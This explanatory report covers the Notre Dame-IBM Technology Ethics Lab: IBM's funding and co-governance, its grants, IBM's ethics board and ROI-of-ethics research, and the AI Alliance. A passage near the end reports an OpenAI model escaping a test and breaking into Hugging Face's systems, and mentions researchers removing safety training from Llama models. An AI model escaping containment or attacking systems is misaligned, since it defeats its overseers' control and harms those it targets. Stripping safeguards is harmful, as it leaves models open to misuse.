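# The Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab: its ties to IBM's AI ethics program, the AI Alliance and Catholic AI ethics initiatives

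## How IBM funds and co-governs the Lab

The Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab (the Lab) is a research unit at the University of Notre Dame, a Catholic university in northern Indiana. It awards grants, runs joint projects with IBM's researchers and holds conferences on the ethics of artificial intelligence and other new technologies. IBM funds the Lab and governs it jointly with the university. Both institutions belong to the AI Alliance, a coalition for open AI development that IBM and Meta launched in 2023. Both also take part in religious discussion of AI. IBM was an early signatory of the Rome Call for AI Ethics, and Notre Dame is home to DELTA, a Christian framework for the technology.

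Notre Dame announced the Lab on June 30, 2020, in *Notre Dame, IBM launch Tech Ethics Lab to tackle the ethical implications*. IBM committed $20 million over ten years. John Kelly III, then an executive vice president of IBM, argued that AI raises ethical issues "broader and more complex than those of past transformative technologies", as Inside INdiana Business reported in *Notre Dame, IBM Launch Tech Ethics Lab*. The Lab would study issues such as bias in facial recognition and who should have access to quantum computers powerful enough to break encryption, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Inside Quantum Technology reposted as *IBM, Notre Dame Launch Lab to Focus on Tech Ethics*.

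The Lab began as a separate unit within the university's Technology Ethics Center, according to the Center's *Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab*. By August 2024 it was part of the newer Institute for Ethics and the Common Good, as Laura Moran Walton noted in *ND-IBM Technology Ethics Lab Opens 2024-2025 Call for Proposals*. The Institute, directed by the philosopher Meghan Sullivan, has donors besides IBM. In November 2026 it won $2.04 million from the John Templeton Foundation for university courses on human flourishing, according to Hannah Heinzekehr in *John Templeton Foundation awards Institute for Ethics and the Common Good*. The grant is slightly larger than IBM's average annual commitment to the Lab.

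The Lab's stated purpose changed along with its address. In its earlier *Mission* statement, the Lab aimed to steer technology "in the direction of more equity and justice". Its *About Us* page now gives the aim as "ethical and human-centered design, development, deployment, and use of technology". Both versions include influencing policy. The Lab gives no reason for the new wording, and nothing ties the wording to IBM. However, the *About Us* page tells part of the Lab's history in IBM's voice ("IBM is proud to team with Notre Dame").

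### Who decides

*Classification as Gift or Grant*, Notre Dame's accounting policy for incoming money, defines two ways a company can support university research. A gift is voluntary and irrevocable. The donor may choose a general purpose for it, but gets no technical reports, cannot set terms on publication, and has no right to reclaim unspent money. A grant, the usual form of sponsored research, is an exchange in which the sponsor pays for defined work over a set period. The sponsor can revoke the money for cause and may attach conditions on publication, intellectual property and reporting.

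Co-governance gives a funder more control than a gift or a grant does, because the funder also holds seats on the body that runs the unit and so keeps a say in what the money is for. Notre Dame's policy has no category for this because it classifies money, not authority, so a co-governed lab could be funded by either a gift or a grant. Neither institution appears to have published which one IBM's $20 million is.

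A six-person steering committee governs the Lab, and Notre Dame and IBM co-chair it and hold three seats each, according to the Lab's *People* page. Notre Dame's members are Sullivan; Jeffrey Rhoads, the vice president for research; and David Go, the vice president for academic strategy. IBM's are Betsy Greytok, a vice president who co-chairs the company's internal AI Ethics Board; Jeffrey Welser, the chief operating officer of IBM Research; and Nick Fehring, IBM's controller. If the committee votes by simple majority, either side's three members can block a decision by voting together, but the Lab gives no voting rule on that page or in its *2025-2026 Annual Report*.

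Notre Dame and IBM also share daily management of the Lab. Megan McDermott is Notre Dame's director, and Sara Berger, a senior research scientist at IBM, is IBM's director. A second IBM employee, Jungmin Lee, manages operations, so IBM employs two of the three administrators listed in the annual report. Three Notre Dame professors serve three-year terms as program chairs and develop their own research under the Lab's name.

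This balance has shifted. The founders planned for two co-directors. Elizabeth Renieris, a specialist in data governance, became founding director in January 2021, and a year later Greytok was co-director for IBM. An earlier *People* page, probably from 2024, lists Nuno Moniz of Notre Dame as the only director. It lists three people from IBM in the administration: Lee; Heather Domin, the Lab's associate director, who led IBM's responsible AI initiatives; and Catherine Quinlan, IBM's vice president for AI ethics. Since then, a research scientist has become IBM's leading figure at the Lab. The steering committee has changed less. Greytok has replaced Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and the other five members are the same.

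### Where the money goes

IBM's commitment averages $2 million a year. The Lab has announced the following research awards.

| Announced | Subject | Projects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Six themes, among them automation and persuasion | More than two dozen | Over $500,000 |
| December 2022 | Auditing AI | 19 | Over $930,000 |
| April 2024 | Large-scale models | 17 | $942,117 |
| May 2024 | Large language models (joint projects with IBM) | 11 | Almost $300,000 |
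| January 2025 | Human-AI collaboration | 6 | $345,000 |
| 2026 | Dignity and agency at work | 5 | Up to $100,000 |

The first two rows come from the Lab's *Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab Announces Funding for Proposals* and *Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab Announces Award Winners From Second Annual CFP* (2022). The count of 19 comes from the Lab's notice of the 2024 awards. The exact 2024 total and the January 2025 figures are in the programme for a campus forum, *2024 CFP Projects* (2025). The joint projects paired ten Notre Dame professors with 15 IBM researchers. The University of Notre Dame announced ten projects in *Notre Dame Faculty and IBM Research Partner to Advance Research in Ethics*, and the Lab later counted eleven. The 2026 figure is a maximum for the first phase, in which each team may receive $20,000 to design a study. Teams that reach a second phase can receive up to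 $100,000 more.

These announced research grants total about $3.1 million, a little under a quarter of the roughly $13 million IBM would have provided between the launch and December 2026 at the average rate. The comparison is rough because IBM may not pay in equal installments. The rest presumably covers salaries, graduate fellowships, the program chairs, conferences, support for journalism, and Ethical Cities, a local program that applies faculty research to problems in the South Bend region. The Lab has not published a figure for any of these, and its latest annual report contains no budget.

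It is also unclear whether the $20 million is cash, staff time or both. The Lab and Notre Dame call it a "commitment" and an "investment" without defining either word. IBM does contribute labour, since Berger and Lee work for the company, and so did the 15 researchers on the joint projects. Those projects received less than $28,000 each on average, too little to pay 25 people for a year's work, which suggests that most of the salaries came from elsewhere. It is unknown whether IBM counts these hours towards the $20 million. If it does, Notre Dame receives less than $20 million in cash.

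The Lab cut its main academic grant round from 17 projects to six in January 2025, citing a shift in strategy towards "other additional collaborations". That round drew 99 applications, while the 2026 call drew ten. Notre Dame faculty lead or co-lead three of the 2026 call's five winning projects. The previous round's rules had barred them from serving as principal investigators.

### The objection to corporate funding

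Critics of such arrangements usually worry that company money influences which ethical questions scholars ask. *The Grey Hoodie Project*, a 2020 paper by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, made a well-known version of this case by comparing technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's earlier funding of science. It argues that both industries used grants to appear responsible, influence individual researchers' plans and find sympathetic academics. Funding can bias the published literature without anyone falsifying a result. If a funder supports ten honest studies of how to deploy a product well and none of whether to deploy it, the literature leans towards deployment.

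Some of the Lab's record fits the objection. In October 2025 it brought nearly 200 senior people from business, technology and academia to IBM's offices in Manhattan for a conference called Raise the Bar. The directors wrote afterwards that the conversations were "directly informing our research agenda for the year ahead". The Lab concluded from the event, among other things, that "ethics must earn their keep", meaning that ethical review lasts in a company when it has a clear link to business value. One of the joint projects built a tool for measuring that value. These are reasonable subjects to study, and a company selling AI to other companies would also like to know about them.

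No project title in the January 2022, 2024, 2025 or 2026 academic rounds includes the name of IBM or any of its products, though one 2024 title includes ChatGPT, and a 2025 team studied the companion apps Replika and Character.AI. This is weak evidence that IBM influences the choice of subjects, because scholars who study the public's use of chatbots have good reason to look at the chatbots the public uses.

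Other grants are hard to explain as IBM protecting itself. The Lab's first call covered manipulative design, the limits of prediction and guardrails for public-private collaborations, according to the Lab's own *2021 at the Lab* (2021). The Lab then funded the legal scholars Woodrow Hartzog, G.S. Hans and Neil Richards to draft model legislation that would impose a duty of loyalty on companies holding people's data, and IBM holds a good deal of data. Two of the 2026 projects are on subjects unflattering to IBM as a seller of AI agents. Paul Leonardi of the University of California, Santa Barbara, is studying firms that enlist workers to encode their own expertise into AI systems, which may then redefine their jobs. Aruna Ranganathan at Berkeley is examining how AI tools intensify work.

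One argument in the Lab's defense is that Notre Dame and IBM hold equal seats. Notre Dame's three votes offer real protection against a project that IBM wants and the university finds improper. They help less when people avoid proposing a project for fear of annoying IBM. IBM's funding commitment ends in 2030, and Notre Dame will presumably want another.

The investigators' independence from IBM is a second safeguard, at least in the open grant rounds. The Lab's *2024-2025 Call for Proposals Application Packet* barred people affiliated with IBM from applying, let recipients keep ownership of their work, and required them to release it under open licences. Recipients had to send the Lab quarterly status reports, but the packet did not require them to show IBM a manuscript. In the joint projects, by contrast, IBM employees are among the researchers. Faculty members can also have ties to the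 company. Tim Weninger, a computer scientist and one of the program chairs, started several projects with IBM in 2025-26 and developed partnerships with Deloitte and Lockheed Martin.

The joint projects have also produced 21 papers in journals and at leading conferences, most of which use peer review. Reviewers check whether a study is sound and new, but not what else the money could have funded. Under a single project, the Lab's *Collaborative Projects* page lists a benchmark for answering questions about nutrition, a food recommendation system and a system of AI agents that collects data from the web. All three passed review at major conferences, but judging by their titles, they look closer to engineering than to ethics.

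The most persuasive reply to the charge that IBM wants to avoid scrutiny is that the Lab funds journalism about AI. In 2024 the Lab joined the MacArthur and Ford foundations in funding a training programme on AI for reporters and editors (*Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab Supports Pulitzer Center's AI Spotlight Series*, 2024). The programme is run by the Pulitzer Center, a Washington organisation that supports reporting on neglected stories. It aimed to train 1,000 journalists and had reached nearly 3,000 by the end of the partnership in 2025. The Pulitzer Center has made the curriculum free to use and adapt. In October 2025 the Pulitzer Center (2025) also named the Lab among the funders of its AI Accountability Network fellowships, which pay for reporting on AI. The Lab has not published how much it gave to the training programme or the fellowships, so outsiders cannot tell whether this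 funding is a large or token part of its budget.

### Rules on independence

A written rule would be better evidence than any of these replies, but the Lab's application packet, current staff page and latest annual report contain none on academic freedom, conflicts of interest between the Lab and its funder, or IBM's review of work before publication. The university's general rules cover part of this. Notre Dame's *Policies and Procedures* states that the university expects research for any sponsor to be published openly and without restriction. It allows for exceptions, which staff must discuss with the research administration before accepting the work.

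Notre Dame's *University Conflict of Interest Policy* (2009), revised in 2024, covers individuals. Faculty, staff and students who can commit university resources must disclose their outside interests every year. Pay from the university does not count as a significant financial interest, so a professor whose Notre Dame salary came indirectly from IBM would not have to declare it as one. The vice president for research, who sits on the Lab's steering committee, is also one of the four voting members of the committee that approves plans for managing conflicts. He steps aside when that committee reviews his own disclosure. The university's *Faculty* list of policies has no title on conflicts of the university as a whole, such as a reluctance to offend a large donor.

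If IBM has a right to see manuscripts before publication, that would be ordinary. Nearly all sponsored research agreements contain a publication clause, according to *Contract Accord 3* (2020), a guide from UIDP, a partnership of universities and companies. Older guidance from the National Academies Press states that sponsors usually obtain a right to review manuscripts. Such clauses can be harmless, such as a few weeks' delay to file a patent, or they can give a sponsor real power over what is published. Neither IBM nor Notre Dame appears to have made public their agreement, which would show which kind of clause, if any, applies to the Lab.

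## IBM's ethics board, Francesca Rossi and their work with the Lab

Two IBM executives who work with the Lab co-chair the company's Responsible Technology Board (the Board), which decides whether proposed uses of AI, and of newer technologies such as quantum computing, fit IBM's principles. They are Betsy Greytok, a member of the Lab's steering committee, and Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist who has worked on one of the Lab's research projects.

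### How the Board reviews a use of AI

In a report for the Board's fifth anniversary, IBM (2024) explained that a review starts in a business unit, where a team takes its proposal to a Focal Point, an employee who handles AI ethics for that unit. The Focal Point asks what kind of data went into the technology, who will use it and where, and whether someone could use it in a harmful way that nobody intended. Focal Points try to reduce the risks themselves and send harder cases to the Board. The reviewers then set guardrails, or conditions on how people may use the technology.

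If a team wanted to sell a bank a model that scores loan applicants, the Focal Point would ask whose repayment records trained the model, which bank staff would see the scores, and whether the bank could reuse the scores to find targets for expensive credit cards.

Rossi described the possible outcomes of a Board review in the Carnegie Council podcast *Can You Code Gut Feeling?* (2022). The Board can approve a product as it stands, approve it with limits on use written into the client's contract, or refuse it. It refuses when the technology is not good enough, when it objects to the use, or when the client does not share IBM's values. The Board's members are senior people from every division, so they can carry out its decisions in their own units.

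The Policy Advisory Committee, a group of IBM's most senior leaders, oversees the Board and helps set how much risk the company will accept, according to a 2023 account by IBM. An office under the chief privacy officer helps prepare the Board's agendas, and a volunteer network of employees promotes its principles.

All of these people work for IBM. Rossi said the company chose not to appoint an outside advisory board because it preferred to work with many organisations instead of taking advice from a fixed few. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge how strict the Board is. IBM's anniversary report contains no count of the uses the Board has approved, restricted or refused.

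The Board also contributes to IBM's products. It published a white paper on the risks of foundation models, the large AI models that developers adapt to many tasks, and IBM turned this into a catalogue of more than 60 risks called the AI Risk Atlas. The catalogue is free, but IBM has also built it into watsonx.governance, software it sells to companies for managing their AI. On IBM's current page about the Board, Greytok and Rossi compare governance to a car's brakes, which they say "give us the ability to drive faster".

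### How the Board changed

According to IBM, the Board received its mandate in 2019 as the AI Ethics Board. Rossi had begun the work earlier, gathering 40 colleagues when she joined the company in 2015 as its global leader for AI ethics, according to Baram's (2021) Fortune article, *How IBM is preparing for a new era of A.I. ethics*.

IBM promised a body that would "discuss, advise and guide (eventually govern)" the development of AI, according to *Responsible Use of Technology* (Ganapini, 2021), a summary of a World Economic Forum case study. Rossi told the Carnegie Council that in its early days the Board was mostly a place for divisions to tell each other what they were doing. IBM later restructured it so that it could make decisions and have the divisions adopt them.

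IBM seems to have renamed the Board in 2025. The Board published an article under its old name that April and a white paper under the new one in August. Christina Montgomery was still co-chair with Rossi in November 2024, but Greytok had replaced her by August 2025. Greytok also replaced her on the Lab's steering committee. Both known holders of that committee seat have been Board co-chairs, though neither institution describes it as reserved for the Board.

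### Rossi's connection to the Lab

Rossi was a professor of computer science at the University of Padua for 20 years. She began to think about the social effects of AI during a fellowship at Harvard in 2015, when she was the only computer scientist among 50 fellows. She is now an IBM Fellow, a senior technical rank, and IBM's Global Leader for Responsible AI and AI Governance, according to IBM Research's *Francesca Rossi*. She is also a past president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scholarly society.

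The Lab's latest annual report lists Rossi only as a researcher on a project about the financial return on AI ethics. She has no seat on the steering committee. Greytok is the Board's link to the Lab's governance. IBM's Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology leads the company's side of the collaboration, while Rossi works in IBM Research.

### The return-on-investment project

Companies often justify spending by its return on investment, which is the gain minus the cost, divided by the cost. This is difficult for AI ethics because much of the gain is indirect. In 2023, the Board launched and sponsored a three-year research effort on the problem, which the Lab helped fund. The effort later became one of the Lab's eleven joint projects with IBM, under the name "The Holistic Return on Investment (ROI) of AI Ethics". Nicholas Berente, a professor at Notre Dame's business school, worked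 on it with Rossi, Heather Domin and Brian Goehring of IBM and with Marianna Ganapini, a philosopher at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte.

Bevilacqua, Berente and colleagues (2023), in *The Return on Investment in AI Ethics*, set out three types of return:

- Economic returns are direct gains, such as new sales, avoided fines and cheaper capital.
- Reputational returns come from the good opinion of customers, employees, investors and governments.
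- Capability returns come from skills and tools that the company can use again. They resemble a financial option, in which a small payment now buys the right to invest later.

The IBM Institute for Business Value, IBM's business research arm, suggested in *Why invest in AI ethics and governance?* (December 2024) that an ethics board might prevent fines, win clients' trust and lead the company to build documentation tools that other departments can use.

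The framework adds up the three returns for each year, reduces the value of later years, subtracts the total cost and divides by that cost. Bevilacqua and colleagues apply this to an imaginary company with $100 million in revenue, which avoids a fine in the second year by spending $1 million on software for managing AI risks. The draft EU AI Act allowed fines of up to 6% of revenue, or $6 million here. The company discounts next year's money by 10%, so avoiding the fine is worth $5.4 million today. After the $1 million cost, the gain is $4.4 million, or 440% of the cost.

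The company next counts favourable press coverage, which it values at $500,000. It then finds that the software could also save $500,000 in testing if the company spends another $300,000 up front. Both benefits arrive in the second year, so each is worth $450,000 today.

The example assumes that without the software the company would certainly have received the largest possible fine. The last column below repeats the calculation with a 10% chance of that fine.

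| Returns counted | Total cost | Return if the fine is certain | Return if the fine has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided fine | $1 million | 440% | -46% |
| Avoided fine and press coverage | $1 million | 485% | -1% |
| Avoided fine, press coverage and testing savings | $1.3 million | 385% | 11% |

When the fine is certain, the testing savings leave the company $150,000 better off but lower the percentage return, because the extra spending earns less per dollar than the original $1 million. When the fine is unlikely, the software pays for itself only if the company counts all three types of return. The chance of a fine would have to be about 19% for the company to break even on avoided fines alone.

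This supports counting indirect returns, but also shows how much depends on guesses. A manager who wants the software can get it approved by choosing a generous figure for press coverage. Bevilacqua and colleagues acknowledged that their framework was "not backed by data". The formula is now a free online tool, IBM's *ROI in AI Ethics Framework Calculator v0.8.5*, which comes with advice to consider effects that users cannot quantify.

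In the paper, Bevilacqua and colleagues gave the Lab as one example of a reputational return. They wrote that IBM invests in ethics research through the Lab's calls for proposals, and that such investments may improve the company's social responsibility ratings and help it keep staff. Critics of corporate funding usually have to infer that a company expects these benefits, but here researchers from IBM and Notre Dame described them in print.

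### Interviews and survey results

The team next looked at how companies justify spending on AI ethics. *On the ROI of AI Ethics and Governance Investments* (Domin, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) contrasts two motives, loss aversion and value generation. Companies motivated by loss aversion want to avoid fines, legal costs and losing customers, while those motivated by value generation seek new benefits, such as better products, more productive staff or protection for vulnerable people.

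The December 2024 report lists nine reasons of the first kind and eleven of the second, and recommends pursuing both. It draws on conversations with more than 30 organisations. The consultancy Oxford Economics conducted 15 in-depth interviews for it. One interviewee, a senior vice president at Fidelity Investments, argued that a company saves money by building a common foundation for AI ethics once instead of having each team build its own.

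The project's largest study, the IBM Institute for Business Value's *The AI ethics trust engine* (October 2025), surveyed 915 executives in 19 countries. It sorted companies by the share of their AI budget spent on ethics, including training, tools, staff, consultants and research. The top quarter spent at least 10% and the bottom quarter 5% or less. Over two years, the top quarter reported 30% higher operating profit from AI than the bottom quarter. This difference is relative, so if AI raised profits by 6% at companies in the bottom quarter, for example, it would have raised them by 7.8% at those in the top quarter.

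The survey does not show that spending on ethics caused the difference. Companies with more experience of AI may both earn more from it and spend more on ethics. The report acknowledges a probable link with experience and describes the contribution of ethics spending as modest. The profit figures are the executives' own estimates of AI's contribution. Even so, the introduction says the research "helps resolve" the debate over whether ethics is a business necessity.

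IBM also has a commercial interest in the answer. The Board sponsored the research, Rossi is one of the report's authors, and the report begins with a list of IBM's consulting services and software. Some results are less favorable to ethics boards. Among the executives, 53% said their company's governing bodies for AI ethics were ineffective, though this finding could also help IBM sell its advice on AI governance.

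### Does ethics have to pay?

A company that funds ethics because it is profitable has a reason to stop when it becomes unprofitable. The framework counts returns to the company, so harm to other people matters only if a customer, employee, investor or government reacts to it. Suppose a lender's model wrongly rejects some applicants, who never find out why, and no regulator notices. Fixing the model would cost $1 million and bring in nothing, a return of -100%, so the lender has no reason under this framework to help the applicants, even though they were treated unfairly.

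A business case can still lead companies to fund useful work. A global financial services firm in the study reviewed all 165 features of a credit-scoring model, asking why each might affect someone's ability to repay a loan. It removed three because its team found no causal link to repayment. The firm's executive in charge of AI governance saw lower reputational risk as a key part of the business case for such work.

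*Making Sense of AI Ethics and Governance Investments* (Ganapini, Berente and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to answering the objection. It draws on interviews with 34 managers, who explained the spending in two ways. Some gave ethical reasons, such as doing the right thing or living up to the company's values. Others gave instrumental ones, such as complying with the law or saving money.

Instrumental reasons led to measurable goals and seemed to have real effects, but they encouraged short-term thinking and could look insincere. Ethical reasons brought in senior executives and made people accountable, but often came without a clear plan. Ganapini and colleagues therefore recommend combining the two.

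This is sensible advice when a manager's ethical and financial reasons support the same decision. It helps less when they conflict, and 62% of the executives in the 2025 survey reported regular tension between business goals and ethical values. Part of the argument against insincerity is also financial, since a company that looks insincere loses trust and then money. When ethics and profit conflict, the Board's power to refuse a sale is a better safeguard, provided the Board uses it to refuse profitable sales.

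### A student's work on synthetic data

The Lab's externship programme places Notre Dame graduate students in IBM business units for 12 weeks in the summer. Perla Khattar, a doctoral student in law who specialises in digital privacy, was the first to take part, in 2025. She worked on synthetic data, artificial data that imitates real records. For example, a bank might train a fraud detector on invented transactions instead of exposing its customers' accounts.

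Khattar and her IBM colleagues studied how such data can reduce bias and privacy risks or create new ones. According to the Lab's annual report, they were particularly concerned about companies that treat it as a low-risk substitute for real data. The research led to two peer-reviewed papers, still forthcoming when the report appeared, and contributed to a Board-sponsored white paper.

The white paper was IBM's *Unlocking AI Opportunities with the Responsible Generation and Use of Synthetic Data* (2025). It names Khattar as one of 14 contributors, and Greytok and Rossi as co-chairs of the Board. The risks it covers include model collapse, in which a model becomes less accurate after repeated training on the output of other models, and the possibility that outsiders could identify real people from synthetic records. Most of the risks are familiar problems that synthetic data makes worse. The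 paper classes only one as new, the risk that developers generate data about marginalised groups without consulting them. It recommends involving subject experts, keeping records of how developers made the data, and testing models against real data where appropriate.

The white paper also promotes IBM's products. Its case study of IBM Synthetic Data Sets lists four benefits and one limitation, which is that the ready-made data may need adapting to unusual needs. Khattar, a Notre Dame student, is named on the paper through the collaboration, but the paper does not identify who wrote which part, so Khattar may have had nothing to do with the case study.

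For summer 2026, the Lab planned to send three more students to IBM's main research centre in New York State. They were to work on safety tests that account for culture, the use of human experts in evaluating AI, and rules for communication between AI agents.

### The facial recognition case

In 2020 IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition software. The following year Ganapini cited IBM's willingness to rethink the technology as evidence that the company was building values into its designs. She disclosed that she was working with a team led by Rossi at the time.

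In 2023 journalists reported that IBM had a contract to develop a biometrics system for the UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing and immigration. IBM replied that the work was consistent with its 2020 commitment and that the system was not for mass surveillance.

The disagreement is largely about the term "general-purpose". A company can stop selling a product that anyone could use to identify faces and still build a system for one client. The Board's standard questions suit such a contract well because the data would be sensitive, the users would include police and immigration officers, and a later government might want to use the system more widely. The Board could have approved the contract with restrictions, but it is unclear whether the Board reviewed it. IBM's anniversary report, published more than a year after the news reports, mentions neither the withdrawal nor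 the contract.

### Whether the Lab and the Board review each other

The Lab does not appear to review IBM's products. Its latest annual report covers grants, joint research, conferences and student placements, but no audit of anything IBM sells.

The Board might have some authority over the Lab's joint projects. According to IBM's 2023 account, its remit includes the company's own research and communications, and Rossi has said that it supervises IBM's partnerships with outside organisations, such as the United Nations and the European Commission. Neither account mentions the Board reviewing, changing or stopping a study by the Lab.

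The Lab's research could still affect what IBM sells. IBM wrote in 2024 that it uses findings from its research and partnerships to develop its products. It gave the governance process behind its Granite AI models as an example, but did not connect that process to the Lab.

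## What Notre Dame joined when it joined the AI Alliance

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance on December 5, 2023, with more than 50 founding members and collaborators, including the University of Notre Dame. Others included the chipmakers AMD and Intel, the model-sharing site Hugging Face, NASA, the physics laboratory CERN, and universities such as Yale and Tokyo. According to the alliance's launch statement, members would form working groups to develop open AI models, safety tests, software for a wider range of AI chips, training for students and researchers, and educational material for the public and policymakers.

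Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic did not join the AI Alliance. All of them except Amazon already belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, a group concerned with the safety of the most advanced models (ITPro, *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?*). Darío Gil, then head of IBM's research division, complained that discussion of AI had focused on "a very small number of institutions". When Weiss asked him which ones, Gil replied, "You know who" (Weiss, 2023, *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*).

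### What Notre Dame said it would bring

The Rev. John Jenkins, then Notre Dame's president, said AI could serve the common good or undermine it, and that the university would lend "a distinctive voice and perspective" to the conversation. Jeffrey Rhoads, the vice president for research, expected the university's engineers, data scientists and ethicists to work with AI labs around the world and with companies that bring new technology to the public. In its announcement, the university also promised to draw on its research and teaching in technology ethics.

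The announcement says that IBM was leading the coalition but doesn't mention the Lab, IBM's $20 million commitment to it, or Rhoads's seat on its steering committee. The omission may be innocent, since the university joined as a whole and the Lab is not the member. Even so, the Lab was Notre Dame's closest link to IBM on the subject of the announcement, and one sentence would have been enough to disclose that link.

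IBM also funds university research well beyond the Lab. Gil told Weiss that the company had committed about $100 million to university AI research over five years. It is unclear whether this includes any of the Lab's funding.

### What a founding member does

The University of Notre Dame's *News* (2023) carried the headline "Notre Dame joins IBM, Meta, other partners in founding new AI Alliance", and Rhoads called the university a "founding partner". Little of the organisation existed yet, so the term may overstate Notre Dame's part in designing it. The Dartmouth's *Administrators, professors discuss Dartmouth's entry into AI Alliance* (2024) reported that a month after the launch, the provost of Dartmouth College, another early member, was still asking, "What are the rights and responsibilities of every member of the group?"

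The University at Buffalo was one of 28 members that the Alliance added in February 2024, and the director of its AI institute also called the university a founding member, according to University at Buffalo's *UB joins AI Alliance* (2024). The title "founding member" seems to mean only that an institution joined early.

Dartmouth received its invitation after a former Dartmouth researcher working at IBM contacted a professor. Notre Dame does not appear to have explained how it came to be invited. Many universities without an IBM-funded ethics lab also joined, so the Lab is not needed to explain Notre Dame's membership, though it may have made the invitation easier to send and accept.

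Universities pay no fee. The Alliance expects them to give time, staff or other resources to at least one working group or project, and to attend its meetings, according to the AI Alliance's *How are member organizations expected to contribute to the Alliance?*. Members choose projects "based solely on their interest and priorities", according to slides that the AI Alliance (2024) prepared for a NASA workshop. The Alliance's published terms do not appear to give founding members any extra vote or guaranteed seat.

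### Two nonprofits and IBM's chairman

By June 2025 the Alliance had more than 180 member organisations. That month, the AI Alliance (2025) announced that it had split its work between two nonprofits, a 501(c)(3) and a 501(c)(6), which are legal types named after sections of the US tax code. A 501(c)(3) exists for charitable, educational or scientific purposes. Donors can usually deduct their gifts from taxable income, and the law limits how much it can lobby. A 501(c)(6) is a trade association that promotes its members' common business interests. It can lobby much more freely, but donors can't deduct gifts to it as charitable contributions.

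| | AI Alliance Community | AI Alliance Innovation Association |
|---|---|---|
| Legal type | 501(c)(3), with recognition by the tax authorities pending in November 2026 | 501(c)(6) |
| Purpose | Research and education | Industry advocacy, policy and standards |
| Cost to members | No fee, but members contribute resources | Annual dues of $1,250 to $75,000 |
| Board in August 2026 | Anthony Annunziata of IBM (chairman) and five others | Annunziata is the only director listed |

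Dues in the Association buy influence. According to the AI Alliance's price list, a company that pays $75,000 gets a seat on the program steering committee and can comment early on research. It can also publish four opinion pieces a year and have anyone write them, and the example given is an academic. If a professor wrote one for a company and the article did not disclose this, readers could mistake a member's paid benefit for independent scholarship. Under the AI Alliance's newer membership tiers, top-paying members get a seat on the policy steering committee, and members in the next tier get a vote for that committee.

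Annunziata, IBM's director of AI open innovation, has helped lead both nonprofits since they began. He was originally meant to co-chair each board with a representative of Meta. In April 2026, the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page still described Meta's seats as "to be announced", but by August it listed neither those seats nor one intended for the Swiss university ETH Zurich. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who left Meta to co-found a startup and also teaches at New York University, is now a director of the Community and its chief science adviser.

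The five other directors could outvote Annunziata on the Community's board. The Association's board is harder to judge because the AI Alliance listed three directors in June 2026 but only one in August, which may reflect a change in progress. If the August list is complete, an IBM employee is the only director of an organisation that plans to brief Congress on AI policy.

IBM's staff also run some of the Alliance's daily work. The Alliance's lead for Europe is based at IBM's research lab in Zurich. Three of the four people leading the education group come from IBM and the fourth from Meta, according to the AI Alliance's *Skills & Education Working Group*. Universities would have been an obvious choice to lead the work on education.

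### Has Notre Dame taken part?

Notre Dame was still a member in late 2024, when Business Report's *The elite AI Alliance has a new member* listed it among the Alliance's universities. Notre Dame probably still belongs, since neither side appears to have announced a departure, but there seems to be no public confirmation from 2026.

There is also no clear public record of a Notre Dame researcher working on an Alliance project, and the Lab's 2025-26 annual report does not mention the Alliance. Individuals can join working groups, so some Notre Dame faculty may have done so without publicity. Other universities have been more specific about their plans. When Stony Brook University (2026) joined in July, it named the institute that would lead its participation and the project it would join, Project Tapestry. In that project, institutions around the world develop advanced models together while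 keeping local control.

Notre Dame's participation in another coalition is easier to document. In 2024 it joined a US government consortium on AI safety. Within weeks, members of computer scientist Nitesh Chawla's team attended a meeting on red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, according to The Observer's *Notre Dame joins consortium to develop safe artificial intelligence* (2024).

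Notre Dame's researchers work with IBM through the Lab. For example, Chawla and Nuno Moniz joined two IBM researchers on a project about AI designs that handle long texts and complex reasoning better than current models, according to the Lab. The Alliance membership looks like a much weaker tie than the Lab and has led to little visible work.

### The dispute over open models

The Alliance's central claim is that open innovation makes AI safer and spreads its benefits. "Open" covers a range of practices. A developer can publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Stricter definitions of open source also require the training data and code. Lazzaro (2023) reported in *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance wants to redefine the 'open' debate* that, at the launch, IBM's Sriram Raghavan declined to give the Alliance's definition and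 proposed that members work out different levels of openness.

The safety argument is that outsiders can examine a model more thoroughly when they have a copy. A university team can test a downloaded model for bias, retrain it and test it again without asking anyone. With a closed model, the team usually sees only the model's answers, and the company can change the model during the study.

George Cybenko, an engineering professor at Dartmouth, said that universities "cannot compete" with companies because research now takes huge resources. Free models let universities do work they could not otherwise afford, so Notre Dame and other academic members have their own interest in openness.

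Hugging Face relied on an open model in July 2026 after an attacker broke into its systems. The company first tried leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the analysis it needed, so it used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The attacker was an OpenAI model that had escaped from a test, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026). The Open Secure AI Alliance is separate from the AI Alliance. Nvidia launched it to share open security tools, and IBM was among its founders.

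The case also shows the difficulty. An open model that helps a defender without refusing may help an attacker just as readily.

The main objection to releasing weights is that nobody can recall them. A company can change a closed model for every user at once if it discovers a dangerous flaw, and it can suspend the account of someone who is misusing the model. It can do neither with copies that people have already downloaded. Users can also remove the safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, within minutes in the case of Llama 3.

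Supporters of openness usually reply that critics should count only the harm that a release adds. If a criminal can get the same help from a search engine or by tricking a closed chatbot, publishing the weights changes little. This argument works well for weak models but poorly for models that can do something dangerous for the first time. Supporters also reply that open communities can build safeguards too. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) presents the proceedings of a Columbia University meeting on openness as a route to safety. The contributors included people from Meta and Hugging Face, but also one from Google DeepMind, whose parent company stayed out of the Alliance.

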